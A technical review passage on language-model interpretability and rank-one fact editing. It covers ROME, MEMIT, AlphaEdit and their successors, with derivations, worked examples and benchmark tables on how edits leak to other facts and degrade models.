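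Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the coordinates gives the diagonal the role of $h_3$. They argue that real models are different, because a similar rotation would have to mix an MLP's activations with the residual stream, and the two have different functions. Wu and colleagues answer that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a faithful direction will usually contain a disconnected part. They regard the MLP results as facts about the model's geometry, and potentially as evidence of hidden causal structure.

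They also doubt the evidence from real models. The MLP direction made GPT-2 switch to the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. A fall in log-odds can look large without changing behaviour. If the right name's probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the log-odds fall by about half, but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several heads write and read the signal, so no single component should be expected to flip the answer.

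Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism of the experiments is about a further test where Makelov and colleagues changed facts in GPT-2 XL. They optimized a separate direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction only has to produce one fixed answer, and many directions could probably do that. The criticism is weaker for the names task, where the test sentences used new names, objects, places and wording. It also matters less for weight editing than for interpretability, because ROME fits each edit to a single fact in much the same way.

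The two groups agree on more than the word "illusion" suggests. Wu and colleagues reproduced the contrast between the two locations. Their patches succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Both groups expect directions like the MLP one to be common. Atticus Geiger, a co-author of the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small data set. It recommends searching in the residual stream, which no earlier component can bypass, and checking more than a direction's effect on the output.

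### More than one explanation can fit

If several explanations fit a model equally well, there may be no single normal mechanism to find. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough for every candidate explanation to be listed. Several circuits, meaning sets of connected components, reproduced a network's behaviour without error. Several algorithms also matched its internal computations perfectly, and a single algorithm could match several subspaces.

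*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) looked for the same problem in pretrained language models from three families. It tested every subset of the group of neurons that an explanation would report for a question. Alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

An alternative route may also already be active before the intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points to earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits wrote the answer at the same time during step-by-step reasoning. Some of the successful edits in Hase and colleagues' study may therefore have used a route that was already active but had scored low in tracing. Their data can't distinguish this explanation from the one Makelov and colleagues propose.

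### Whether an inactive route leads to off-target effects

Training does not push a model to switch on an inactive route only for the inputs that a later researcher has in mind, but this does not imply that an intervention using such a route will affect other inputs.

A patch affects only the run in which researchers apply it, but a rank-one edit stays in the weights and adds $(b^\top h)\,a$ to the layer's output for every key $h$, so $b$ determines which inputs it affects. In the two-dimensional example, suppose the output equals $h_2$. An edit with $a = 2$ and $b = (-0.5, 0)$ adds $-h_1$ to the output, which changes B's output by 2, as the patch did. It also changes the output by 1.5 for an unrelated input with $h_1 = -1.5$, but has no effect on one with $h_1 = 0$. Before the edit, $h_1$ had no effect on the output, so training would not have pushed it toward zero on unrelated inputs. A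 different $b$ might leave some of those inputs unaffected, and ROME chooses its $b$ to keep the average change small on a sample of Wikipedia text.

The same formula applies if $a$ points along a route the model uses all the time. Editing along that route may carry its own risk. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also reports growing evidence that models reuse components across tasks, so an edit to a shared component could disturb every task that relies on it.

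Using an inactive route also gives later layers values they never received in training. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) build a small network by hand to show what can go wrong. The network sorts inputs into classes A and B, and the intervention adds the average difference between the classes to a B input to turn it into an A. For one of the two B inputs, this works only because it switches on a hidden unit that stays off for every natural input. The researchers then add a third class, C, which depends on that unit and on a context value. When the context value is below 0.75, the altered input still comes out as A, so testing only low values would make the intervention look perfect. Between 0.75 and 1, it comes out as C, an answer the original network never gives in that range.

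This proves that such failures are possible, but it gives little evidence of how often they occur in language models. Grant and colleagues examined three common kinds of intervention on real models, including average-difference vectors, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural range. They stress that this can be harmless, for instance when the movement is entirely in directions that don't affect later layers.

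Grant and colleagues' closest test of the consequences used artificial data with ten classes. They trained a small classifier and a set of directions on one group of classes, then patched along those directions in the other group. The further the patched activations were from natural ones during training, the less often the patches worked on the new classes, and this distance explained 73% of the variance in success. Directions trained to keep patched activations close to natural ones did better. The test measured generalization, not specificity, so it supports only part of the worry about inactive routes. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild version of the same training also brought patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate, but they did not measure its effect on unrelated behaviour.

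## Rank-one fact edits and the other inputs they reach

In a rank-one edit, the row vector determines which inputs the edit affects. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing; Meng et al., 2022) computes this vector by treating $W_2$ as a linear memory. Meng and colleagues tested the method mainly on GPT-2 XL (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Both models are now outdated, but researchers still use and extend the equation.

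### Choosing where to edit

To decide where to edit, Meng and colleagues ran causal tracing on 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored one original activation at a time, at one layer and one token, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

Restoring activations had a large effect at the last token of the prompt in late layers, where any model has to hold its answer, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. Restoring the activation at that subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 percentage points on average. The researchers then tested the MLPs and attention separately. Restoring the output of a single layer had almost no effect, so they restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers together. At the last token of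 the subject's name, the MLP outputs brought back up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs 1.6.

From this they hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs look up a subject's properties when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They edited layer 18 of GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, always at the subject's last token.

Traces of individual facts can differ from this average. For the location of Mitsubishi Electric's headquarters, the trace pointed to "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026), in *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, traced three phrasings of the Eiffel Tower's location in GPT-2 XL and got layers 12, 16 and 20. Regardless of this variation, Hase and colleagues found that tracing does not predict where an edit will work.

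### One matrix as a memory

Write $W$ for the second MLP matrix, $W_2$, at the chosen layer. Put the stored keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. Meng and colleagues assume that $W$ maps keys to values with the smallest possible total squared error, which means that

$$W K K^\top = V K^\top.$$

The edited matrix $\hat W$ should keep this error as small as it can while mapping the subject's key $k_*$ exactly to a new value $v_*$. This is a least-squares problem with the constraint $\hat W k_* = v_*$. Its solution has an extra term with an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier for each output coordinate):

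$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top.$$

Subtracting the first equation from the second removes $V$. With $C = KK^\top$, which is symmetric, what remains is

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top.$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ and using the constraint gives

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

Calculating the edit doesn't require knowing the stored values or listing the stored keys. Everything else the matrix does enters the calculation only through $C$, which records how large each coordinate of the keys tends to be and which coordinates tend to be large together. Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from 100,000 keys, taken at every token of randomly chosen Wikipedia articles, not only at names.

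Placing random texts before the subject when computing $k_*$ helps the edit work in different contexts. Without these texts, ROME's combined score for efficacy, generalization and specificity on GPT-2 XL fell from 89.2 to 86.1.

The value $v_*$ comes from a separate optimization that leaves the weights alone. The researchers replace the MLP's output at the end of the subject's name with a vector $z$, then adjust $z$ by gradient descent to minimize

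$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z(o_* \mid x_j + p)\;+\;\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z(\cdot \mid p')\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid p')\big).$$

In this formula, $p$ is the prompt, $x_j$ is one of the random texts, $o_*$ is the new answer, and $P_z$ gives the model's probabilities with $z$ in place. The first term makes the new answer likely. The second keeps the model's continuation of a prompt $p'$ such as "Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location to Paris. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the whole edit took about two seconds on one graphics card.

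### How much of the change reaches another key

The update equation also gives the edit's effect on any other key $k$. The change in the layer's output is

$$(\hat W - W)k = (v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}.$$

The edit shifts every key's output along the same line, and the fraction sets the size of the shift. The fraction is 1 for $k_*$ and 0 only if $k_*^\top C^{-1}k = 0$. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) explains this condition using whitening, a change of coordinates that rescales the keys by $C^{-1/2}$ so that no direction is more common than any other. The condition holds when the two keys are at right angles in the new coordinates. An edit with no effect on other facts would require $k_*$ to be at right angles to all of their keys, which is impossible if the model stores more facts than the key space has dimensions.

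Suppose keys have two coordinates and the subject's key is $k_* = (1, 1)$. If $C$ is the identity matrix, then $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 2$, and the keys $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ each have an inner product of 1 with $k_*$, so both receive half the shift. Now suppose the first coordinate is common in the sample text and the second is rare, so that $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. Then $C^{-1}$ has ¼ and 1 on its diagonal, and $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_* = 1.25$. The key $(1,0)$ now receives $0.25/1.25 = 0.2$ of the shift, and $(0,1)$ receives $1/1.25 = 0.8$.

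| Key | Share of the shift, $C = I$ | Share of the shift, $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$, the edited subject | 1 | 1 |
| $(1,0)$, common | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| $(0,1)$, rare | 0.5 | 0.8 |

The two shares add up to 1 in both columns because the two keys add up to $k_*$ and the layer is linear. $C$ therefore changes only how the total shift is divided, putting more of it on the rare key. Averaged over the sample text, the squared share is $4 \times 0.2^2 + 0.8^2 = 0.8$. Equal shares would give $4 \times 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 1.25$, so the uneven split is better on average, though worse for the rare key.

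How much a key is protected from the edit therefore depends on the text used to estimate $C$. If the researcher had sampled text in which the second coordinate was more common, the shares would swap, even though the model and the fact were the same. Keys that Wikipedia articles seldom produce, perhaps those from computer code or casual chat, get less protection than their importance to users justifies.

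The same fraction governs how an edit generalizes, because the edit has to reach the keys of other phrasings to change them. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, measured the fraction in Llama-3.1-8B for English edits and the same facts in other languages. It averaged 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese and 0.025 for Hindi. They then trained the model to represent translations similarly, which raised the fraction to 0.858 for German and 0.618 for Hindi. Edits succeeded about as often as before in Hindi (49.6% before, 50.2% after) and less often in German (72.6% before, 61.2% after). The fraction can only scale the shift, and most of the change the other languages needed was in a different direction.

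Unrelated text can produce keys similar to a subject's key. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Keys to Robust Edits*, searched 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for keys with a high $k_*^\top C^{-1}k$ for subjects in CounterFact. The closest unrelated match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists that ended in "Kobe", and for the BMW Z3 it was one that ended in "The Toyota Celica". Rewording a subject's name generally cut the similarity to its original key from 1 to below 0.4. The scores for unrelated text are not divided by $k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*$, so they can't be read as the share of an edit that Kobe Bryant would receive. Still, the results suggest that no single $k_*$ can cover every name for a subject and avoid every similar name.

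### Two keys where there should be one

For about two years, some ROME edits also destroyed the model outright. After a single edit, it might repeat one word forever. In 2024, two groups independently traced this to the published code: Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*. The equation uses the averaged key $k_*$ everywhere, but the code used the key $k_u$ from the bare prompt, with no random text before it, in two places:

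$$\hat W - W = (v_* - W k_u)\,\frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_u}.$$

If $k_u$ and $k_*$ are similar, this makes little difference. If they are nearly at right angles after whitening, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large.

Take the earlier example with $C = \mathrm{diag}(4,1)$ and $k_* = (1,1)$, and suppose the bare prompt gives $k_u = (1, -0.24)$. The denominator is then $0.25 - 0.24 = 0.01$ instead of the correct 1.25. The key $(1,0)$ receives 25 times the intended shift, $(0,1)$ receives 100 times, and $k_*$ receives 125 times. Checking only $k_u$ would not reveal the damage, because it receives exactly the intended shift.

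Yang and colleagues compared edits that caused a collapse with ordinary ones. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 0.04 for the collapse cases and 9.60 for the others. The worst collapse case raised the model's perplexity from 69 to 26,085.

Nearly all of these cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J had a one-token subject at the very start of the prompt. The first token in these models can attend only to itself, and its keys lie far from those of later tokens. Putting random text before the subject moves it out of first position, so $k_*$ is an ordinary key while $k_u$ is not. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B do not have this problem because they add a special marker before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, these models collapsed too. They did not explain 21 other collapse cases in Llama-2-7B, all with subjects ending in a full stop.

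The corrected version, which Gupta and colleagues call r-ROME, uses $k_*$ throughout. Yang and colleagues tested the same correction, and the highest perplexity among the GPT-2 XL collapse cases fell to 71, but only 5.2% of those edits succeeded. The corrected edit acts on $k_*$, while the bare prompt still produces $k_u$, a very different key that the edit barely affects. When the researchers put random text before the test prompts as well, efficacy rose to 100%, though only 16.9% of these edits carried over to rephrased prompts. The correction stops the collapse, but the subject's key still depends just as much on its position.

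The correction matters less on ordinary edits. Gupta and colleagues found that across 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, the correction raised the score on similar subjects from 75.8% to 80.6% and the score on rephrased prompts from 96.3% to 99.1%. Meng and colleagues had measured 78.9% on similar subjects with the original code, so part of the gain on similar subjects may come from a low baseline. In GPT-2 XL, the score on similar subjects rose only from 75.8% to 76.4%.

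Some researchers have switched to the corrected version, and *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) uses it as its main editor. But the old failure is still easy to reproduce. Benz and colleagues ran ROME on GPT-2 XL using EasyEdit, a widely used library of editing methods. An edit to "China is located on the continent of" raised perplexity 50-fold. Similar damage did not occur with an edit about Germany, with the name in mid-sentence, or one about Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token.

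### Loud facts

CounterFact's prompts about similar subjects test for off-target effects where they are likely under the leakage equation. Other sights in Paris, for example, are likely to have keys close to the Eiffel Tower's. ROME did well on these prompts. After edits to GPT-2 XL, the true answer was more probable than the false one on 75.4% of them, less than three percentage points below the unedited model's score.

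None of these prompts mentions the edited subject. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, tested prompts that do. They used ROME to edit a small GPT-2 model so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. When the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Mentioning the Louvre also raised the scores of related words such as "Vatican". They call such edits "loud facts".

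The CounterFact+ test set places the edited statement before each of the original specificity prompts. For an edit that makes the model treat English as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, an original prompt might be "The native language of Montesquieu is". The CounterFact+ version is "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The correct answer to both is French.

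They also added a second measure, because comparing only "French" with "English" would miss a change like the one to "Vatican". It is the KL divergence between the next-word probabilities of the original model, $P$, and the edited one, $P^*$, over the whole vocabulary:

$$\sum_w P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{P^*(w)}.$$

The researchers made one edit at a time. Besides ROME, they tested MEMIT, which extends ROME by spreading the change over several layers, and constrained fine-tuning, which trains one layer but limits how far each weight can move. The table gives the share of prompts for which the true answer remained more likely than the false one in GPT-J.

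| GPT-J | CounterFact | CounterFact+ | Gap to the unedited model, old test → new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 | |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.04 → 0.30 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0.01 → 0.23 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.04 → 0.09 |

The added sentence lowers the unedited model's score too, by 0.20, so the fall in ROME's score from 0.79 to 0.33 overstates the edit's effect. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues suggest that the unedited model's drop may be due to recency bias, a tendency to repeat words that have just appeared.

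The last column allows for this by comparing each edited model with the unedited one on the same prompts, and a large gap remains for ROME and MEMIT. This comparison is still imperfect because the score counts only which of two answers is ahead. If the added sentence brings many pairs of answers close to a tie, an edit with the same small effect as before will reverse more of them.

The KL measure does not depend on which answer is more probable, and it also grew much more for the two key-value methods. It rose about fivefold for ROME and elevenfold for MEMIT, compared with 60% for constrained fine-tuning. The edits therefore change the model's predictions more when the prompt mentions the edited subject.

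Constrained fine-tuning scores best on the new test, although it looked no better than ROME on the old one. This is partly because it changes the model's behavior less. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, the model gave the new answer to only 47.9% of rephrased prompts after constrained fine-tuning, compared with 99.1% after ROME.

### Attention to the edited subject

A cleaner test uses prompts that mention the subject without repeating the false statement. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, testing models on the subject's other properties after each of 1,683 edits, made one at a time. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, for example, a model might complete "The color of Eiffel Tower is" with "New York". Unedited GPT-J gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on 79.7% of these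 prompts. After a ROME edit, that figure fell to 11.9%, and the average probability was 48.4% for the false answer and 3.3% for the true one.

The leakage equation explains why the edit affects these prompts. A token in these models cannot attend to later ones, so the key at the end of "Eiffel Tower" cannot depend on the words that follow. ROME also averages $k_*$ over different preceding texts so that the words before the name matter less. The edit therefore applies a large part of the shift regardless of the question, and a correct answer depends on how later layers use it. ROME optimized $v_*$ to produce the new answer to one question, and penalized changes to the model's predictions on only one other kind of prompt, "{subject} is a".

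Meng and colleagues had already seen signs of this. When they used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model described the game as a long-standing standard for Microsoft Office.

Wang and colleagues attribute the failures to attention. In their account, heads in the middle and upper layers attend too strongly to the edited subject, and its new property crowds out whatever else the prompt contains. They offer three pieces of evidence from GPT-J:

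- They copied parts of the edited model's computation into the unedited one, on prompts that begin with the edited statement, as in CounterFact+. Attention outputs from six neighbouring layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 3.7 percentage points, and MLP outputs by up to 4.6. The full edit lowered it by 5.3.
- The more a prompt's attention pattern changed, the more probable the false answer was. The correlation was 0.49 for these prompts and 0.62 for prompts about the subject's other properties.
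- When they gave the edited model the original attention weights in ten neighbouring layers, the probability of the false answer fell by 54.0% on one of the two tests and by 89.6% on the other.

The last result is the strongest because it comes from changing the attention weights, not just observing them. It shows that the error travels through attention, but not that it starts there. Attention moves information between tokens, so reducing it would weaken the influence of a bad vector at the subject's position, whatever made that vector bad.

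An example from Benz and colleagues suggests that the vector itself is unusual. They read off the most likely next word at each layer of GPT-2 XL for the prompt "Elon Musk was born in". In the unedited model, "South" became the most likely word at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17, "Germany" was the most likely word by layer 24. This is only one fact, but it fits the idea that an edit writes its answer more strongly than the model writes its own.

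Wang and colleagues propose a repair that acts on the vector, called Selective Attention Drift Restriction. While optimizing $v_*$, they identify heads whose attention from the last token to the subject exceeds that of every head in the same layer of the unedited model. They then penalize the KL divergence between the old and new attention patterns of those heads. The rest of ROME stays the same. Applying the penalty to all heads worked less well, which suggests that some change in attention is harmless or even necessary for the edit.

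In GPT-J, the penalty raised the score on the subject's other properties from 11.9% to 27.8%, still far below the unedited model's 79.7%. On prompts that begin with the edited statement, it raised the score from 30.4% to 49.4%, compared with 62.0% for the unedited model. The score on rephrased prompts fell from 99.6% to 96.4%.

### Single edits on newer models

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on the 2024 model Llama-3-8B. The first two columns show the share of prompts for which the new answer scored higher than the old one. The other three show the share for which the true answer scored higher than the false one.

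| Llama-3-8B | Edited prompt | Rephrased prompt | Similar subjects | Same subject, other properties | Similar subjects, after the edited statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 9.4% | 9.5% | 87.2% | 92.7% | 64.3% |
| ROME | 99.9% | 99.5% | 82.2% | 29.4% | 52.2% |
| ROME with attention penalty | 99.8% | 96.9% | 83.2% | 47.7% | 58.5% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 99.5% | 82.5% | 17.4% | 30.6% |
| MEMIT with attention penalty | 99.8% | 98.9% | 83.0% | 35.4% | 45.6% |

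On the original kind of specificity prompt, a single edit still lowers the score by only about five points. The score drops most on other questions about the edited subject, and the penalty recovers less than a third of that drop.

Using a newer or larger model does not reliably reduce the damage. ROME did less damage in Llama-3-8B than in GPT-J on the last two measures, but MEMIT did more. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest model Wang and colleagues tested, ROME's score on prompts that begin with the edited statement fell from 58.3% to 8.8%.

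The same methods score differently on other measures. Yan and colleagues tested single edits on Llama-2-7B and found that ROME left 96.1% of related facts intact, and r-ROME 95.8%. By their stricter standard, which requires the new answer to be the model's top prediction, ROME succeeded on every edited prompt but on only 63.8% of rephrased ones. It succeeded on about 62% of prompts with a reworded subject, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". This fits their finding that the keys for different names of one subject have low similarity.

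An edit can also change many of a model's predictions while its accuracy stays stable. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) includes a case in which accuracy on facts that should have stayed the same was 38.6% before editing and 41.1% after, but the edited model's top prediction matched the original's only 49.5% of the time. Measures that compare the two models' outputs directly, such as KL divergence, can detect such changes even where the original model was wrong.

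Leakage also accumulates when researchers apply many edits to the same weights. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports that after 3,000 ROME edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct kept only 1% of its original predictions on unrelated prompts.

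## Protecting other facts with an approximate null space

Anyone who maintains a model would want to correct thousands of facts, and each correction starts from weights that earlier ones have changed. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how the damage from successive edits adds up. They applied ROME to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J one fact at a time, using four random sets of 1,000 CounterFact records in which no subject appears twice.

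The damage came in two phases. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but scores on similar subjects fell steadily and the model lost some of its earlier edits. Because no two edits shared a subject, losing earlier edits was an off-target effect. The model also got slightly worse at ordinary tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Then, after 100 to 1,000 edits, it suddenly lost almost all its earlier edits along with its ability to do the other tasks, and new edits began to fail.

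With ROME, a single edit triggered the collapse, and the same edit also disabled a fresh model. Edits like this moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones, and the mismatched keys in ROME's published code probably explain many of them. MEMIT also collapsed, but only after about 1,400 edits on GPT-J, and it lost roughly a third as many earlier edits as ROME. The edit just before its collapse did not disable a fresh model, so the damage had built up over the whole sequence.

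### From a penalty to a projection

MEMIT, the method of *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts at once. Let $K_1$ hold the keys of the new facts and $V_1$ their new values, and let $K_0$ and $V_0$ hold the keys and values to preserve. MEMIT looks for the weight change $\Delta$ that minimizes

$$\|(W+\Delta)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda\,\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

Unlike ROME, MEMIT does not require the new facts to fit exactly, a difference that *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out. Since $WK_0 = V_0$ before the edit, the preservation penalty is just $\lambda\|\Delta K_0\|^2$. With $C = K_0K_0^\top$ and $R = V_1 - WK_1$, the solution is

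$$\Delta = R K_1^\top\,(K_1K_1^\top + \lambda C)^{-1}.$$

For one fact with key $k_*$ and required change $r$, this becomes

$$\Delta = \frac{r\,k_*^\top C^{-1}}{\lambda + k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*},$$

which is ROME's edit with $\lambda$ added to the denominator. The change therefore reaches other keys in the same proportions as before. Raising $\lambda$, which is 15,000 for GPT-J, shrinks the leak and the intended change by the same factor.

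Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to escape this trade-off by restricting where the weight change can act. They multiply $\Delta$ by a projection matrix $P$ chosen so that $PK_0 = 0$. Then

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0 + \Delta\,(PK_0) = V_0.$$

If $PK_0$ is exactly zero, the layer responds to every preserved key exactly as it did before, however large $\Delta$ is. The preservation penalty then has nothing left to do, so Fang and colleagues drop it and minimize

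$$\|(W+\Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta P K_p\|^2.$$

The regularization term $\|\Delta P\|^2$ keeps the weight change small, and $\|\Delta P K_p\|^2$ protects the facts inserted by earlier edits, whose keys are $K_p$.

The projection $P$ is built from the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Each eigenvalue is the sum of the preserved keys' squared components along its eigenvector, so an eigenvalue of zero means that no preserved key has a component along that direction. The eigenvectors with zero eigenvalues span the null space, and $P$ projects onto it.

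Even an exact $P$ would protect only some texts. Fang and colleagues estimate $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia samples, and the guarantee covers a text only if every token's key is a linear combination of the sampled keys. A prompt that mentions the edited subject contains a key the edit is supposed to act on, so the guarantee does not rule out "loud facts".

### When no direction is empty

With real keys, $K_0K_0^\top$ usually has full rank. Every direction then has some preserved key with a nonzero component along it, no eigenvalue is zero, and the null space contains only the zero vector. An exact $P$ would be the zero matrix, so no edit could change anything. *LOKI* (2026) and *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) both describe the usual workaround, which is to treat small eigenvalues as zero. Fang and colleagues give the cutoff as 0.01, while Liu and colleagues cite 0.02 as an example.

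A small eigenvalue can still matter. Suppose the preserved keys have an eigenvalue of 0.015 in some direction. With a cutoff of 0.02, the projector treats this direction as empty. Suppose also that the edit key has a component of 0.1 along it and no component in any other permitted direction, and that the edit must change the layer's output by 1. The weight change then needs a size of $1/0.1 = 10$, and it disturbs the preserved outputs by

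$$10 \times \sqrt{0.015} \approx 1.2,$$

which is more than the intended change. If $K_0K_0^\top$ is an average over the keys, 1.2 is the typical disturbance for each one. If it is a sum over 100,000 keys, 1.2 is the combined disturbance, or about 0.004 per key.

This calculation leaves out AlphaEdit's regularization term. If that term has coefficient $\mu$, the edit minimizes $(0.1x - 1)^2 + \mu x^2$, where $x$ is the size of the weight change, which gives $x = 0.1/(0.01 + \mu)$.

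| Regularization weight $\mu$ | Weight change | Share of the intended change achieved | Disturbance to preserved outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 9.1 | 91% | 1.1 |
| 0.01 | 5 | 50% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 |

Real edit keys have components in many permitted directions, so a weight of 1 does not severely weaken real edits in this way. For any edit, a cutoff of 0.02 keeps the disturbance to at most $\sqrt{0.02} \approx 0.14$ times the size of the weight change. The projector alone does not limit the disturbance, because it does not limit the size of the weight change.

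MEMIT would hardly have changed the weights in this direction, because its penalty there is $15{,}000 \times 0.015 = 225$ per unit of squared weight change, compared with 1 in AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit rounds the eigenvalue down to zero, which discards the information that the direction was in use.

Verma and colleagues note that the projection also weakens an edit whose own key lies largely along the protected directions. Researchers estimate the null space from a finite sample, as *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) stresses, so the projector would be approximate even without a cutoff.

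### Leakage over thousands of edits

Liu and colleagues measured the disturbance $\|(W+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|$ over 2,000 successive edits to Llama-3-8B. In theory AlphaEdit should keep the disturbance at zero, but it grew with the number of edits and was often larger than MEMIT's.

They also examined the term that protects earlier edits. It helps the model remember those edits, as expected, but it also preserves general abilities, which is more surprising. They argue this is because successive edits with overlapping keys push the weights in overlapping directions, and the term removes much of that overlap. They prove that the term reduces the total weight change, provided no two edits push the weights in opposing directions. Shrinking every edit is a poor substitute. When they doubled MEMIT's $\lambda$, or replaced the earlier edits' keys with random ones, the weights moved somewhat less but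 fewer edits succeeded.

BetaEdit repairs AlphaEdit in two ways. It restores MEMIT's preservation penalty, so that edits along directions just below the cutoff are penalized. It also rebuilds the projector every 1,000 edits to exclude directions that earlier edits have used. *EvoEdit* (2025) had already proposed a projector that changes as edits accumulate, with a proven bound on the error from the cutoff.

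The table shows efficacy on CounterFact after long sequences of single edits. Liu and colleagues count an edit as successful only if the new answer is the model's top prediction. All three methods include the term for earlier edits.

| Model and method | 300 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 99.3% | 87.1% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 0% | 0% |
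| Llama-3-8B, BetaEdit | 96.8% | 89.0% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 97.8% | 74.5% | 27.2% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 95.9% | 82.6% |
| GPT-J, BetaEdit | 98.8% | 96.6% | 86.0% |

How much the leakage matters depends heavily on the model. On Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit collapsed sooner than MEMIT, which has no projector. On GPT-J, MEMIT collapsed sooner, and BetaEdit improved on AlphaEdit by only a few points. Removing either repair reduced Llama-3-8B's efficacy at 5,000 edits to zero but lowered GPT-J's by less than one point.

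BetaEdit keeps the model working, but it does not prevent off-target effects. After 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B answered 10.2% of the specificity prompts correctly, compared with 21.8% before editing. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell less, from 60.1 after 300 edits to 57.4 after 10,000.

The results also depend on editing at the subject's last token. Liu and colleagues also tried editing at the prompt's last token, which is often a common word such as "is". Efficacy on Llama-3-8B was then 54.7% after 300 edits and zero after 2,000. They expect similar problems when several edits concern the same subject, which is rare in CounterFact.

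### A projector that removes almost nothing

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, inspected AlphaEdit's projector. In Llama-3-8B, only a few dozen of the 14,336 key directions had eigenvalues above the default cutoff. The projector removes those and keeps the rest, so it is close to the identity matrix, which would leave an edit unchanged.

They then switched off the projector but kept the regularization. This hardly changed efficacy, generalization or specificity at most of the regularization strengths they tried. Changing the regularization strength had a much larger effect. At $10^{-5}$, successive weight changes grew by many orders of magnitude and all three scores collapsed. From $10^{-3}$ upward, the changes stayed bounded, and between $10^{-3}$ and 1 the average of the three scores on Llama-3-8B varied by less than one point.

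Lowering the cutoff makes the projector remove more directions. This raised specificity but sharply reduced efficacy and generalization. Yang and colleagues conclude that the removed directions carry both information about preserved facts and information needed for the edits.

Fang and colleagues had earlier reported that adding their projection to three other editing methods improved editing performance by an average of 28.24%, which seems to contradict Yang and colleagues. Yang and colleagues did not repeat that test. A few dozen directions can hold a large part of the keys' total length, so removing those directions may help a method that limits its weight changes poorly, even if it adds little to AlphaEdit.

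FisherEdit replaces the projector with a separate penalty for each weight. It minimizes

$$\|\Delta K_1 - R\|^2 + \|\Delta K_p\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i,j} F_{ij}\,\Delta_{ij}^2,$$

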